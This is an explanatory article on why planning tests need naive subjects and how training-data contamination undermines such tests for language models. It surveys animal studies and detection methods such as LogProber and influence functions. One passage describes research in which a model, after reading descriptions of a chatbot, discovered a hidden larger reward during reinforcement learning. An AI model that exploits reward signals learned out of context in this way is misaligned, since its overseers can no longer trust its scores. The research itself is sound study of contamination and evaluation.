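# Novelty requirements of planning tests for models trained on internet text

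## Why animal planning tests need naive subjects

A planning test is an experiment in which the subject can succeed by working out, before it acts, what its possible actions would lead to. Psychologists have given such tests to children, apes, monkeys and birds. More recently, researchers have given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text. In the tests for animals and children, the subject must never have encountered the task, because a subject that has practised it may succeed through earlier learning alone. This novelty requirement is hard to apply to language models, because the text they learn from may include the experiment, its solution and the published dispute over what success proves.

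An ape picks up a hook and carries it to a room where, an hour later, it can use the hook to reach a bottle of juice. The ape may have chosen the hook by considering what each object would let it do later. This is online planning, which means working out a course of action at the time of the test by considering what possible actions would lead to. Alternatively, hooks may have led to juice so often that the ape now picks up any hook it sees. An observer who watches only the test cannot distinguish these explanations, because the ape's movements are the same in both cases. The difference lies partly in the animal's history, so experimenters look for a naive subject, one with no earlier experience of the task or of anything that would teach its solution. A naive subject can still have general knowledge. For example, a child may know that keys open boxes and still be naive about a particular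 box.

The learned response comes from associative learning, a well-studied mechanism. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal comes to respond to one stimulus because it has regularly come with another, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had accompanied food. In instrumental conditioning, the consequences of an act strengthen or weaken it, so a cat that opens a puzzle box by accident opens it faster on later occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes associative learning as the alternative that researchers regularly try to eliminate before they credit an animal with anything more complex. Philosophers dispute whether it should be the default explanation. Its supposed simplicity is hard to define, and the argument that it is widespread among animals may be circular if researchers attribute every ambiguous case to it. Whichever explanation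 researchers favour by default, they need naive subjects, because seeing a choice that practice and planning would both produce does not help to decide between them.

### The spoon test and its four criteria

The best-known planning test comes from an Estonian children's story retold by the psychologist Endel Tulving. A girl dreams of a birthday party with chocolate pudding, her favourite, but she can't eat any because every guest needs her own spoon and she has none. The next night she goes to bed holding a spoon. Tulving believed that only humans have mental time travel, the ability to re-experience past events and imagine future ones. According to *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014), he proposed the test as a way to prove him wrong, because an animal that passed an equivalent would "force the rejection" of his view.

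In a spoon test, the subject must choose an object in advance, away from the problem it will be needed for. *Children's mental time travel into the future* (Ayson and Atance, 2024) describes the usual version for children. The child meets a problem in one room, such as a locked box without a key, and later, in another place, picks one of several items to take back. Children begin to pass at around age four. Ayson and Atance note that the girl in Tulving's story fetches her spoon unasked, whereas the experimenter prompts the child to choose.

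An animal can choose correctly in a planning test for reasons other than planning. In 2010 Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set out four criteria for these tests: single trials, novel problems, separate contexts and several domains. *Foresight beyond the very next event* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2013) restates the criteria and gives the reason for each.

Single trials keep the subject from learning during the test. If the experimenter repeats the same choice and rewards every success, the later successes may result from conditioning. A single trial also ties success to the memory of one particular event. Novel problems rule out learning from before the test, because the subject has no history of rewards with these objects. A study that meets only one of these criteria can't rule out the other kind of learning.

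The subject must encounter the problem and make its choice in separate contexts, at different times and places, so that it sees no cues to the answer when choosing and has to draw on long-term memory. Redshaw and Suddendorf fault an earlier study of children because the problem stayed visible while the children chose. Scarf and colleagues raise the same concern about the first spoon test with apes, in which the animals could see the baited apparatus behind a barrier while they picked their tools.

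Tests must cover several domains because an animal may have a specialised aptitude that looks like foresight. Birds that hide food are the standard example. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) records the objection that their success in food-hiding tasks may come from specialised memory. Suddendorf makes a similar point in Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*, contrasting these birds with humans, who can imagine virtually any event. Suddendorf and Corballis, who proposed the criteria, no longer agree about animals. According to the same article, Corballis has joined the psychologists who doubt that humans are unique in this respect.

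Prior training is also a problem in memory research. Davies and Clayton (2024) explain in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* that an animal that has learned to expect a memory test can decide on its answer during the event. It then only has to remember that answer, and may never think back to the event. Researchers address this with unexpected questions about details the animal had no reason to treat as important.

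Redshaw and Suddendorf built their own experiment on the criteria, giving 24 four-year-olds two kinds of problem. In the box task, the experimenter showed the child how a square key opened a box with a square keyhole, and the child tried it twice. The experimenter then presented a box with a triangular keyhole, which the square key did not open. In the food task, the child fed a strawberry to a toy tiger and then met an elephant that liked bananas, but no banana was available. Each child did one task with a delay and the other without.

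In the condition without a delay, the child walked to the other side of the room and picked one of six items without being able to look back. In the condition with a delay, the child spent 15 minutes on unrelated activities in a second room before seeing the six items. The child had learned that a bucket would go back to the first room when a five-minute sand timer ran out, and could put one item in it. The bucket separated the children from the item they chose, so they were saving it for later.

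Without a delay, 22 of 24 children (91.7%) chose correctly, and with a delay, 12 of 24 (50%) did. Guessing would give 16.7%. The high success rate without a delay shows that the problems themselves were easy at this age. Six children explained their delayed choice by the item's future use, and all six had chosen correctly. Of the other 18, six chose correctly, which is not reliably better than guessing, so the evidence for foresight comes mostly from the six who mentioned future use.

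The experimenters had never rewarded these children for using a triangular key, so a history of reward with that object cannot explain the result. But novelty does not rule out all other explanations. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, notes that a child in a spoon test may simply know that the key is useful for the box, without picturing any later event.

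When Redshaw and Suddendorf wrote, no animal study had produced compelling positive evidence under all four criteria. Scarf and colleagues think it is unrealistic to require single trials for animals, because nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen. The apes in the studies they reviewed had between 14 and 17 trials each on the same problem. Scarf and colleagues also argue that conditioning explains the results poorly. It should produce fairly uniform performance, but scores in the first ape study ranged from 13% to 94%. Monkeys are good at associative learning, but six long-tailed macaques failed every trial. Conditioning should also make a tool less attractive over repeated trials if it brings no immediate food.

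Their trial-by-trial table allows a stricter analysis using only the first trial, on which five of the 19 apes chose the right tool, took it away and brought it back. At the chance level Scarf and colleagues use, two or three would have succeeded by guessing. The difference is small and comes from small groups in different studies. The apes had also been rewarded for practicing with the tool before the first trial.

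### What rewarded practice can do alone

Lind used a computer simulation to test how much that practice could achieve by itself. He applied it to two studies. Mulcahy and Call (2006) had claimed flexible planning in orangutans and bonobos, and Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) had claimed it in ravens. Both teams trained their animals on the critical objects first. The apes learned to insert a tube into an apparatus, in at least three and then eight trials, and to reach a bottle with a hook, in at least five. The ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus, in at least three and then five trials, and to hand a bottle cap to a human in exchange for food, in 35. The ravens also spent five minutes with the objects later used as distractors, which never earned them a reward.

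In the tests, the animals chose between an object they had practised with and three distractors. They could use what they had taken after a delay of up to 14 hours for the apes and 17 hours for the ravens. A correct choice generally led to food again, so the animals were still being rewarded throughout the tests.

Lind's simulated animal stores two kinds of number. One, v(S→B), is the estimated value of performing behaviour B when it meets stimulus S. The other, w(S), is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. Each time the animal meets S, does B and arrives at a new stimulus S′, both numbers change:

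Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here Δ means "change in", u(S′) is the inborn value of the new stimulus (high for food, zero for a stone), and w(S′) is its acquired value. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the learned values. Lind's model allows a separate rate for each equation, but he set both at 0.2. After each experience, the value of the act and the value of the stimulus that preceded it therefore both move a fifth of the way towards the total value of whatever followed the act. The probability of choosing each behaviour is proportional to exp(βv), so behaviours of higher value are chosen more often, and β controls the amount of exploration.

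The term w(S′) passes value back from the food to the stimuli that precede it. Suppose that food is worth 6, as in Lind's simulations, that the stone and the apparatus start at zero, and that acting carries no penalty. When the animal first drops the stone into the apparatus and gets food, the apparatus gains a value of 1.2, a fifth of 6. The stone gains nothing yet, because the apparatus was still worth zero when the stone led to it. On the second round the stone leads to an apparatus worth 1.2 and gains 0.24, and on the third it reaches about 0.62. With enough practice the stone's value approaches that of the food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers use it when they teach a rabbit to work for the sound of a clicker. An animal with such values will take the stone even when neither the food nor the apparatus is in sight. Lind stresses that the model has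 no means of simulating different outcomes, even though the animal looks prepared for the future.

Lind ran 500 simulated subjects through each procedure with the same learning settings. They chose the useful objects above chance, as the real animals had. The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments, because they had more practice and had learned that the distractors were worthless. They passed over a small piece of food in favour of the stone or the bottle cap, a choice that Kabadayi and Osvath had taken as a sign of self-control. When Lind removed w and left only the first equation, the subjects no longer learned to pick the tool and increasingly chose the small reward. The simplest form of associative learning therefore fails to reproduce the animals' choices, but a richer form reproduces them without any looking ahead.

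The simulation matched the pattern of the results better than the exact figures. It underestimated the ravens' success with the stone, perhaps because Lind's simulated subjects had none of the rich experience of hand-raised birds. It did worst on the experiment that Mulcahy and Call designed to rule out conditioning, in which an ape that brought back the hook received food without having to use it. The apes brought back the hook in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation, and Lind doubts that anyone can interpret that number.

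Lind's results counter one of Scarf and colleagues' arguments by showing that a tool need not lose its attraction over the trials if every correct choice leads to food, even an hour later. Because he compared averages, his results don't explain the wide differences between individual apes, which Scarf and colleagues also raise. Lind claims only that these studies cannot rule out associative learning. That is enough to weaken them as evidence of planning, since the experimenters had themselves given the animals a learning history that could produce the behaviour.

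### Making the right tool depend on the occasion

An animal can choose the correct object without planning if past rewards have made that object valuable. To control for this, an experimenter can reward the animal for using several objects and change which one is correct from trial to trial. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, cite an experiment by Dickerson, Ainge and Seed in which preschoolers saw a problem and then chose between two high-value objects, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered which problem they had seen. They might have passed an ordinary spoon test, which offers a single attractive object among dull ones.

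Boeckle and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a test of this kind. The team included researchers who had published opposing interpretations of earlier animal studies, and it registered the design in advance. The birds learned to get meat out of a tube with a stick, collapse a platform in a box with a stone, and drop a hook into a food dispenser. They then learned a sequence of events, always with the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for one minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one of the three tools, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and it could return to the tube. In some of these training trials the tube held only apple and the choices included meat, so the best choice was the meat rather than a tool.

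In the test, the crows saw the platform box and the dispenser in alternating trials. The stone worked only for one and the hook only for the other. The stick, which had earned the most food during training, was now always wrong. A bird that chose the tool with the best record would fail every time, and a bird that repeated its last success would also fail.

Nine crows began the training. Three did not learn to use the tools well enough and two did not master the sequence, which left four for the test. In ten trials, one bird chose correctly nine times, two chose correctly seven times, and one chose correctly three times. Guessing would give two correct choices on average. The three successful birds would still be above chance if they had learned to ignore the ball and the apple and were choosing among three tools. Boeckle and colleagues found no sign of improvement over the ten trials, so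 learning during the test probably does not explain the results.

Boeckle and colleagues tested only four crows and say they cannot completely exclude some form of associative learning. The crows had already practised using each tool with its own device. The only new part was using the stone or the hook in a sequence of seeing a device, choosing a tool, waiting and returning. A crow that remembered the platform box might therefore have chosen the stone because it had learned to associate the two, without thinking about going back. To test this, the researchers suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the bird after showing it. A crow that anticipates what it can do later should then switch to the apple, whereas one that relies on the learned association should keep taking the stone.

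### How much a pass is worth

The likelihood ratio quantifies these arguments. It is the probability of a test result if the subject plans, divided by the probability of that result if it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has six objects, one of them right, and that a planner passes 90% of the time, while a subject without a plan guesses and passes one time in six. A pass then favours planning by 0.90 ÷ 0.167, or 5.4 to 1. It should raise an initial 50% estimate of the probability of planning to about 84%, and an initial 10% estimate to 37.5%.

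Now suppose the subject has a stored solution to the task, so that it would also pass 90% of the time by recall. The ratio becomes 0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1, so a pass gives no evidence about whether the subject planned or recalled the solution.

The experimenter usually does not know whether the subject has a stored solution. If a subject that does not plan has an even chance of having one, it passes about 53% of the time, halfway between 90% and one in six, and the ratio favouring planning falls from 5.4 to 1.7. Even a one-in-ten chance lowers the ratio to 3.75. Adding tests helps only when the subject has no stored solutions to them. Two passes on unrelated problems favour planning over guessing by 5.4 × 5.4, or about 29 to 1, but the ratio for planning over recalling stored solutions to both is still 1.

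Failures need the same care, because the assumption that planners nearly always pass is optimistic. Martin-Ordas gave 30 adults a narrow container sealed with foil, with a reward at the bottom. They needed one tool to pierce the foil and another to hook the reward out. When the tools were in a different room from the container, only 27% of the adults picked exactly the right pair before starting, compared with 67% when everything was in one room. All of them eventually got the reward. Martin-Ordas suggests that the people in the two-room version accepted another walk to save mental effort.

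If planners pass the task 90% of the time, as in the six-object example, a failure counts against planning by about 8 to 1. If they pass only 27% of the time, that ratio drops to 1.1 to 1. Pass rates could be that low because a subject that can plan may not bother to, or may plan one step at a time.

### Why "naive" is doubtful for a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers first train it on text such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Whatever the network can do with grammar,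 history or puzzles results from these adjustments, since nobody enters facts or skills one by one.

Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes answers more probable if human raters prefer them or an automatic check finds them correct. This training can include puzzles and planning tasks. If it does, the model has had something close to the ravens' pretraining, with rewarded practice on the kind of task used in a later test.

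The first stage is a difficulty for language models because they can acquire a history with a spoon test from a description, whereas an animal acquires one by taking part in such a test or in something like it. The report of Redshaw and Suddendorf's experiment, the review by Scarf and colleagues and Lind's simulation all appeared in open-access journals, where web crawlers can find them. Each describes at least one experiment and gives the correct choice, and the review also retells Tulving's story. A model trained on such pages may pass a spoon test by task recall, which means producing a stored solution, or a close adaptation of one, because the task resembles something in its training data. The resemblance can be loose, since ordinary prose often describes people who pack an umbrella for a wet destination or remember the key to a distant cottage. A model may have learned the pattern from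 these examples even if its training data included no psychology papers.

A subject that guesses instead of planning passes one time in six, but a language model that has read the answer may pass as often as a planner without planning. This possibility does not show that a given model recalls the answer, or that it cannot plan. Starting a new conversation for every trial does not help, because the model's weights retain what it learned in training. Lind could state what the ravens had practised before their test, including the 35 exchanges of a bottle cap for food. People outside the company that trained a language model seldom have such a record, and even the developers may find it hard to say what several trillion tokens contain.

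## What language models have read about the tests, and how this is checked

When researchers have no record of what a model has read, they have to consider which kinds of text could have prepared it for a planning test, and then look for signs of each. Suppose, for example, that a researcher turns Redshaw and Suddendorf's box task into a text that ends by asking a language model which of the six objects it would take back to the box with the triangular keyhole. Training text could have helped the model with this task in five ways, listed here from most specific to most general.

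| Earlier exposure | What the training text contained | Would success be task recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item | The researcher's text, word for word, with the answer | Yes |
| Reworded item | The same problem in other words, such as a chest with a three-sided lock | Yes |
| Description of the paradigm | An article explaining that children see a locked box, go to another room and should take back the matching key | Yes, if the model applies the solution in the article |
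| Same structure, another story | A traveller who finds that her plug does not fit foreign sockets and packs an adapter for the next trip | Disputed |
| General know-how | Keys fit locks, and people collect their tools before they start work | No |

A model trained on the exact item or a reworded version only has to repeat the answer or adapt it slightly. A model trained only on an article about the paradigm has to do more, because it must match the task to the test the article describes. Success would still be task recall, since the article gives the right choice and the model need not work out what each of the six objects would let it do.

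The traveller's adapter is harder to classify. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training example as a duplicate of a test item if the two share a logical structure and learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. On a broad reading of that definition, a model that has read the adapter story has been exposed to the box task. But by the same standard few children would be naive subjects, because most four-year-olds have watched someone pack for a trip. Noticing that the box resembles the packing could also count as reasoning by analogy. General know-how is less contentious, since naive children and animals have it too, but there is no sharp boundary between it and stored solutions.

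### Learning a test from a description

Psychologists noticed early on that language models had been trained on descriptions of their experiments. In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) converted twelve classic child-development experiments into text for Google's language model LaMDA. In pilot trials, LaMDA cited earlier papers in its answers. Some of the experiments involve "blickets", objects that set off a machine. Psychologists had coined the word so that no child could know it, but by then it was common in the research literature, and LaMDA's training data included plenty of that literature. The researchers therefore replaced "blicket" with "Zerpda", renamed the Sally-Anne task the Rose-Eliza task, and changed objects and colours.

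With these changes, LaMDA averaged 4.33 out of 5 on social and moral tasks but 1.34 on causal reasoning, which included the blicket experiments. None of the twelve experiments was a spoon test. The citations in the pilot trials show that LaMDA had encountered some of the paradigms, but not how much this helped. New names don't change a task's structure or solution, so a model that knew the blicket experiments well could still have used that knowledge, though LaMDA's low scores on causal reasoning suggest that it could not.

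Many studies took fewer precautions. *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises researchers for reusing prompts from published psychology studies unchanged, because models may simply reproduce text from training. Later work found that models often know more about a test than its wording. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires, and found that the models recalled the questions, knew how psychologists score the answers, and could adjust their answers to reach a desired score. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong evidence of contamination for tests in which people tell a story about a picture. The researchers asked models that accept images whether they had seen the picture, whether it came from a famous test, and what its card number was.

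A model that knows about a test may still fail it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) examined whether models could pass a test after reading about it. They fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on a small set of texts describing seven invented chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the texts included no German answers. The researchers then gave the model Pangolin's name and an ordinary question in English, and counted a reply in German as a success. Other chatbots gave the opposite of an adjective or a country's calling code. Each chatbot had 100 test questions, and the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

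GPT-3, the largest model in the study, scored 2% before fine-tuning. After training on 300 copies of each description, it scored at most 6%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. A harder version split the information between two documents. One said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, and the other said that Pangolin spoke German. The test mentioned only the company, and the best model scored 9%. Even small models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them.

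In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write film reviews. It could earn up to one point for a positive tone and ten for writing in German, though the prompt did not mention German. A model previously trained on text about Pangolin found the larger reward, and after 500 training steps it answered in German 88% of the time. A control model trained without that text never found the larger reward. Descriptions in a model's training text can therefore affect what it learns from later rewards, such as those for solving puzzles.

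The paraphrase result is most relevant to spoon tests, which many authors have described in their own words. But the percentages are dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020 and many current models write out their reasoning, which lets them state a remembered fact before applying it. Berglund and colleagues also chose tasks the models could already do, such as answering in German.

More recent evidence concerns only the ability to act on a description. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. For every rule, at least one model showed clear signs of following it, and for most rules, most models did. The descriptions were in the prompt, so the models did not have to retrieve them from training. A model facing a disguised spoon test has to recognise which description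 applies, retrieve it from training, and act on it.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test. Researchers mostly do this with open models such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish the data. They usually search for identical strings. OpenAI, for instance, looked for 13 consecutive words shared with a test item when it checked GPT-3, and for 50 identical characters when it checked GPT-4. Such a search can find the exact item but will usually miss a reworded version, such as the one about the chest with the three-sided lock.

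Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead. An embedding model converts every passage and every test item into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The search selects the passages whose lists are closest to that of each test item. A language model then judges whether a selected passage states the same task or contains what is needed to solve it. The researchers applied this method to 1% of the text from Olmo 3's first stage of training and to all the data from its later stages.

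They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. Compared with human labels on 190 pairs, the judge missed some kinds of duplicate up to 30% of the time, so the CodeForces figure is probably too low. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. At least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, also appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic without noticing this, and has since corrected the error.

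A string search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the training data contain no reworded copy of a planning task and its answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they contain one such copy, and that the search would catch it 6.5% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a copy only to 48%. With the pass rates from the earlier six-object example, this raises the likelihood ratio of a pass from 1.69 to 1.73.

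Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect of duplicates on test scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, and included worked solutions. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. The researchers estimated that duplicates naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training examples, and at that rate accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that only resembled the problems had almost no effect. The gains mostly did not extend to related tests, but the evidence for this is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test throughout.

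A new planning test item written in an old format may therefore not be novel. A model trained on several published spoon tests might do better on an unpublished one without being any better at planning. The gain could be smaller if the model had only read journal articles, since Spiesberger and colleagues trained their models on worked solutions.

### Asking the model and comparing dates

Researchers who cannot see the training data can ask the model to produce examples of a task. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, tried this and three other checks on twelve models. They count any example that demonstrates the task as a sign of exposure, even if it matches no known item. In a related check, researchers ask the model to solve an item and see whether its answer matches the published one word for word. On a task that involves turning questions into database queries, models that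 reproduced more examples also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.88. Li and Flanigan attribute the higher scores to contamination, but more capable models might be better at both reproducing examples and doing the task.

Direct questions can show that a model knows a paradigm. If it can describe the spoon test and name the right choice, it has encountered a description of the test. Its answers do not show whether it uses that knowledge when it reads about a locked box and six objects, so researchers study this by disguising familiar tasks. A failure to describe the test is even less informative, because a model may use what it has learned without being able to recite it. Li and Flanigan warn that finding nothing through data searches and requests for examples is not evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

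Li and Flanigan's remaining check uses publication dates. If contamination inflates scores, a model should do better on tasks published before its developers collected the training data than on tasks published afterwards. They compared 136 combinations of a model and an earlier dataset with 56 combinations of a model and a later one. Models were significantly more likely on the earlier datasets to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Models fine-tuned for each task did no worse on the later datasets, which suggests that those datasets were not harder.

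A dataset's publication date can also mislead. Li and Flanigan suspected that OpenAI had trained on one dataset before it was published, because the dataset's creators had already used it in experiments with OpenAI's models. The comparison is impossible for ordinary spoon tests with current models, because the literature on these tests is older than the models.

### Measuring how familiar a text is

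A different check uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of the question. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) relies on the observation that a memorised text stops being surprising after a few words. It records the probability the model gives each token in the question, given the tokens before it, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities along the text. If the model has memorised the question, the later tokens have probabilities close to 1 and add almost nothing, so the curve flattens. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.99 add about 0.2 units of surprise, whereas twenty tokens with a probability of 0.2 add about 32. LogProber describes the shape of the curve with a number called the Safe Score, and the researchers treat a score below 1 as a sign of contamination.

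They tested the method on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, and the subject has to work out the price of the ball. The researchers also used new versions, including one about a scarf and a hat, that appeared after their model, LLaMA, was trained. The average Safe Score was −0.40 for the old problems and 2.64 for the new ones. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the new problems and their answers, the average for the new problems fell to −0.83.

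LogProber analyses the question rather than the answer because a model can be confident in an answer without having memorised it. For example, a model given 178178178 can confidently predict the next digit, although it has probably never seen that exercise. But focusing on the question causes errors. When Yax and colleagues trained the model to predict only the answers, not the questions, it answered correctly but LogProber did not detect contamination. When they trained it only on the questions, LogProber reported contamination although accuracy had not improved. The method also needs access to token probabilities, and Yax and colleagues did not test it on models trained on closely similar questions.

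The paper's own comparison shows that when LogProber detects no contamination, a model's success could still be task recall. LogProber classes the scarf problem as unfamiliar, but the problem has the same structure as the bat problem, and the same method solves both. A model that has memorized the bat problem could solve the scarf problem by changing the numbers.

The same difficulty arises with a planning task in *Centaur* (2024), by Binz, Akata and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on 160 psychology experiments to predict human choices. They applied LogProber to their prompts and found no evidence of contamination. The experiments include the well-known two-step task, which tests whether people choose actions by considering where they lead or by repeating what was rewarded before. Binz and colleagues wrote their own transcripts of the experiments, so the wording could be new even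 to a model that had read dozens of articles about the two-step task. The LogProber result applies to the transcripts, and a model could still know the task and its best strategy.

### Do models draw on answers or on procedures?

Even a complete list of what a model has read would not reveal which texts it uses. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to trace individual answers back to training documents. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changed. This is far too expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

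influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and f is the log-probability of the answer. ∇L(x, θ) describes how the model's error on document x varies with the weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the error over all the training data. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) is the change in the weights that extra training on x would cause. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) converts this into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A high positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

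Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents in this way for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics problems. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers found intermediate results for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems in documents with little influence, so the low figures are not simply due to answers missing from the documents.

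The influential documents for the mathematics problems often explained a method. For problems about the slope of a line, code or formulas for calculating slopes appeared among the top 100 documents in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that influenced a model on one slope problem also tended to influence it on others with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

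Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data and may not include the most influential ones, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also acknowledge that they did not examine the later stages of training, and they do not claim that models never retrieve answers.

The distinction between answers and procedures is also less clear for a spoon test than for arithmetic. A text can state that 3 times 7 is 21 without explaining how to multiply, or explain multiplication without using that example. An article about the box task gives the answer and the procedure together, since "take the object that the earlier problem requires" is both a general rule and nearly the solution. An influence ranking for a spoon test would still be informative. If articles about Tulving ranked highest, this would suggest task recall,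 whereas a broad mixture of travel advice, recipes and repair manuals would suggest general know-how.

### Practice in ten planning domains

Researchers can also control what a model learns instead of working it out afterwards. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a known amount of planning data from International Planning Competition domains. A domain is a formal description of a small world that defines the available actions, the conditions for each and its effects. In Blocksworld, for example, the actions move blocks between stacks. A problem adds a starting state and a goal, and a program called VAL checks whether a proposed plan reaches the goal without breaking a rule.

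The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on 40,000 problems they had generated with correct plans, 4,000 for each of ten domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. Its plans for those two domains usually obeyed the rules but looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

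The model had never seen the 1,000 new problems, and the researchers had removed duplicates, so it could not have succeeded by repeating memorised plans. But what it learned was tied to the practised domains, and even to their format. In a second version of the training, the researchers removed time stamps and brackets from the plans without changing the actions. The share of valid plans fell to 72.2%, and in Blocksworld it fell from 90% to 4%. In a third version, they rewarded the model for any valid plan instead of training it only to imitate examples. It then reached 78.1% in the practised domains but still 0% in the other two.

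The experiment shows that a model can score highly on new problems in a familiar domain yet be unable to plan outside it. Solving a new instance of a practised task is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to plan.

The zero does not show what larger models can do. Frontier models, the most capable available, are far larger than Qwen-3-1.7B and have trained on far more varied tasks. Many also reason at length before answering, whereas Belcamino and colleagues trained theirs to give the plan directly. They tested one model in single runs, with only two unfamiliar domains, and limit their conclusion to this setting. They suggest that a transferable ability might appear only after training on many more domains. They controlled only the last stage of the model's training. Rover and Briefcase are public, so Qwen's original training may have included them, although this evidently did not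 help.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can control a model's training data from the start by using only text from before a chosen year. Economists and historians want such models because an ordinary model's training data includes how events turned out. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) write in *A Language Model from 1913* that "any apparent foresight could simply be memorized hindsight". Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text, mostly books, from between 1700 and 1913. Other developers have built Talkie-1930, whose training text ends in 1930, and Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model for classical Chinese.

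If the cutoff holds, TypewriterLM has not read Tulving's story, any spoon test, any later rewording of either, any description of the paradigm, or any of the dispute about these tests. It could still have read other stories with the same structure, because travellers in old novels also pack what they will need. The cutoff also does not remove general know-how.

Some later text may get past the cutoff. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie-1930 correctly named the American president of 1936, and that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Scanning can add librarians' notes and web addresses to old books. Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to follow instructions, since they often use examples from current chatbots. For this stage, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made up of words from a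 passage published before 1914, plus a short list of function words. A current model, Claude Opus, wrote the first 1,000 questions, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

To check TypewriterLM's cutoff, the researchers measured how poorly it predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Their measure, surprise in bits per byte, is the negative log-probability of each description divided by its length in bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. LogProber uses a similar idea, but here the researchers want later text to be unfamiliar to the model. TypewriterLM's surprise increased for events after its cutoff, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat. Llama serves as a control because descriptions of recent events might be harder to predict for other reasons. However, an average over many events cannot rule out a few modern pages in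 the training data.

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on school science questions, everyday descriptions that it had to complete, and historical events, none of which tests planning. It got 27.9% on the harder science questions and 36.1% on the everyday descriptions, where guessing gives about 25% on each. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 51.6% and 65.9%. These results suggest that a failure on a planning test would be hard to interpret, because a model at TypewriterLM's level might fail the box task by losing track of the story. A pass would be more informative, provided that the model also passed simple questions about the story and chose the key more often than when no box had appeared.

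Models with yearly cutoffs would allow a closer comparison. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, the ChronoGPT series has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to keep later knowledge out of financial forecasts. A researcher could give the same spoon test to versions from before and after Mulcahy and Call's 2006 ape study. Later versions may also be better at reading in general, so the researcher would need comparison tasks of similar difficulty that nobody had published in those years. If performance improved only on the spoon test, that would suggest the later models had learned the test from the literature.

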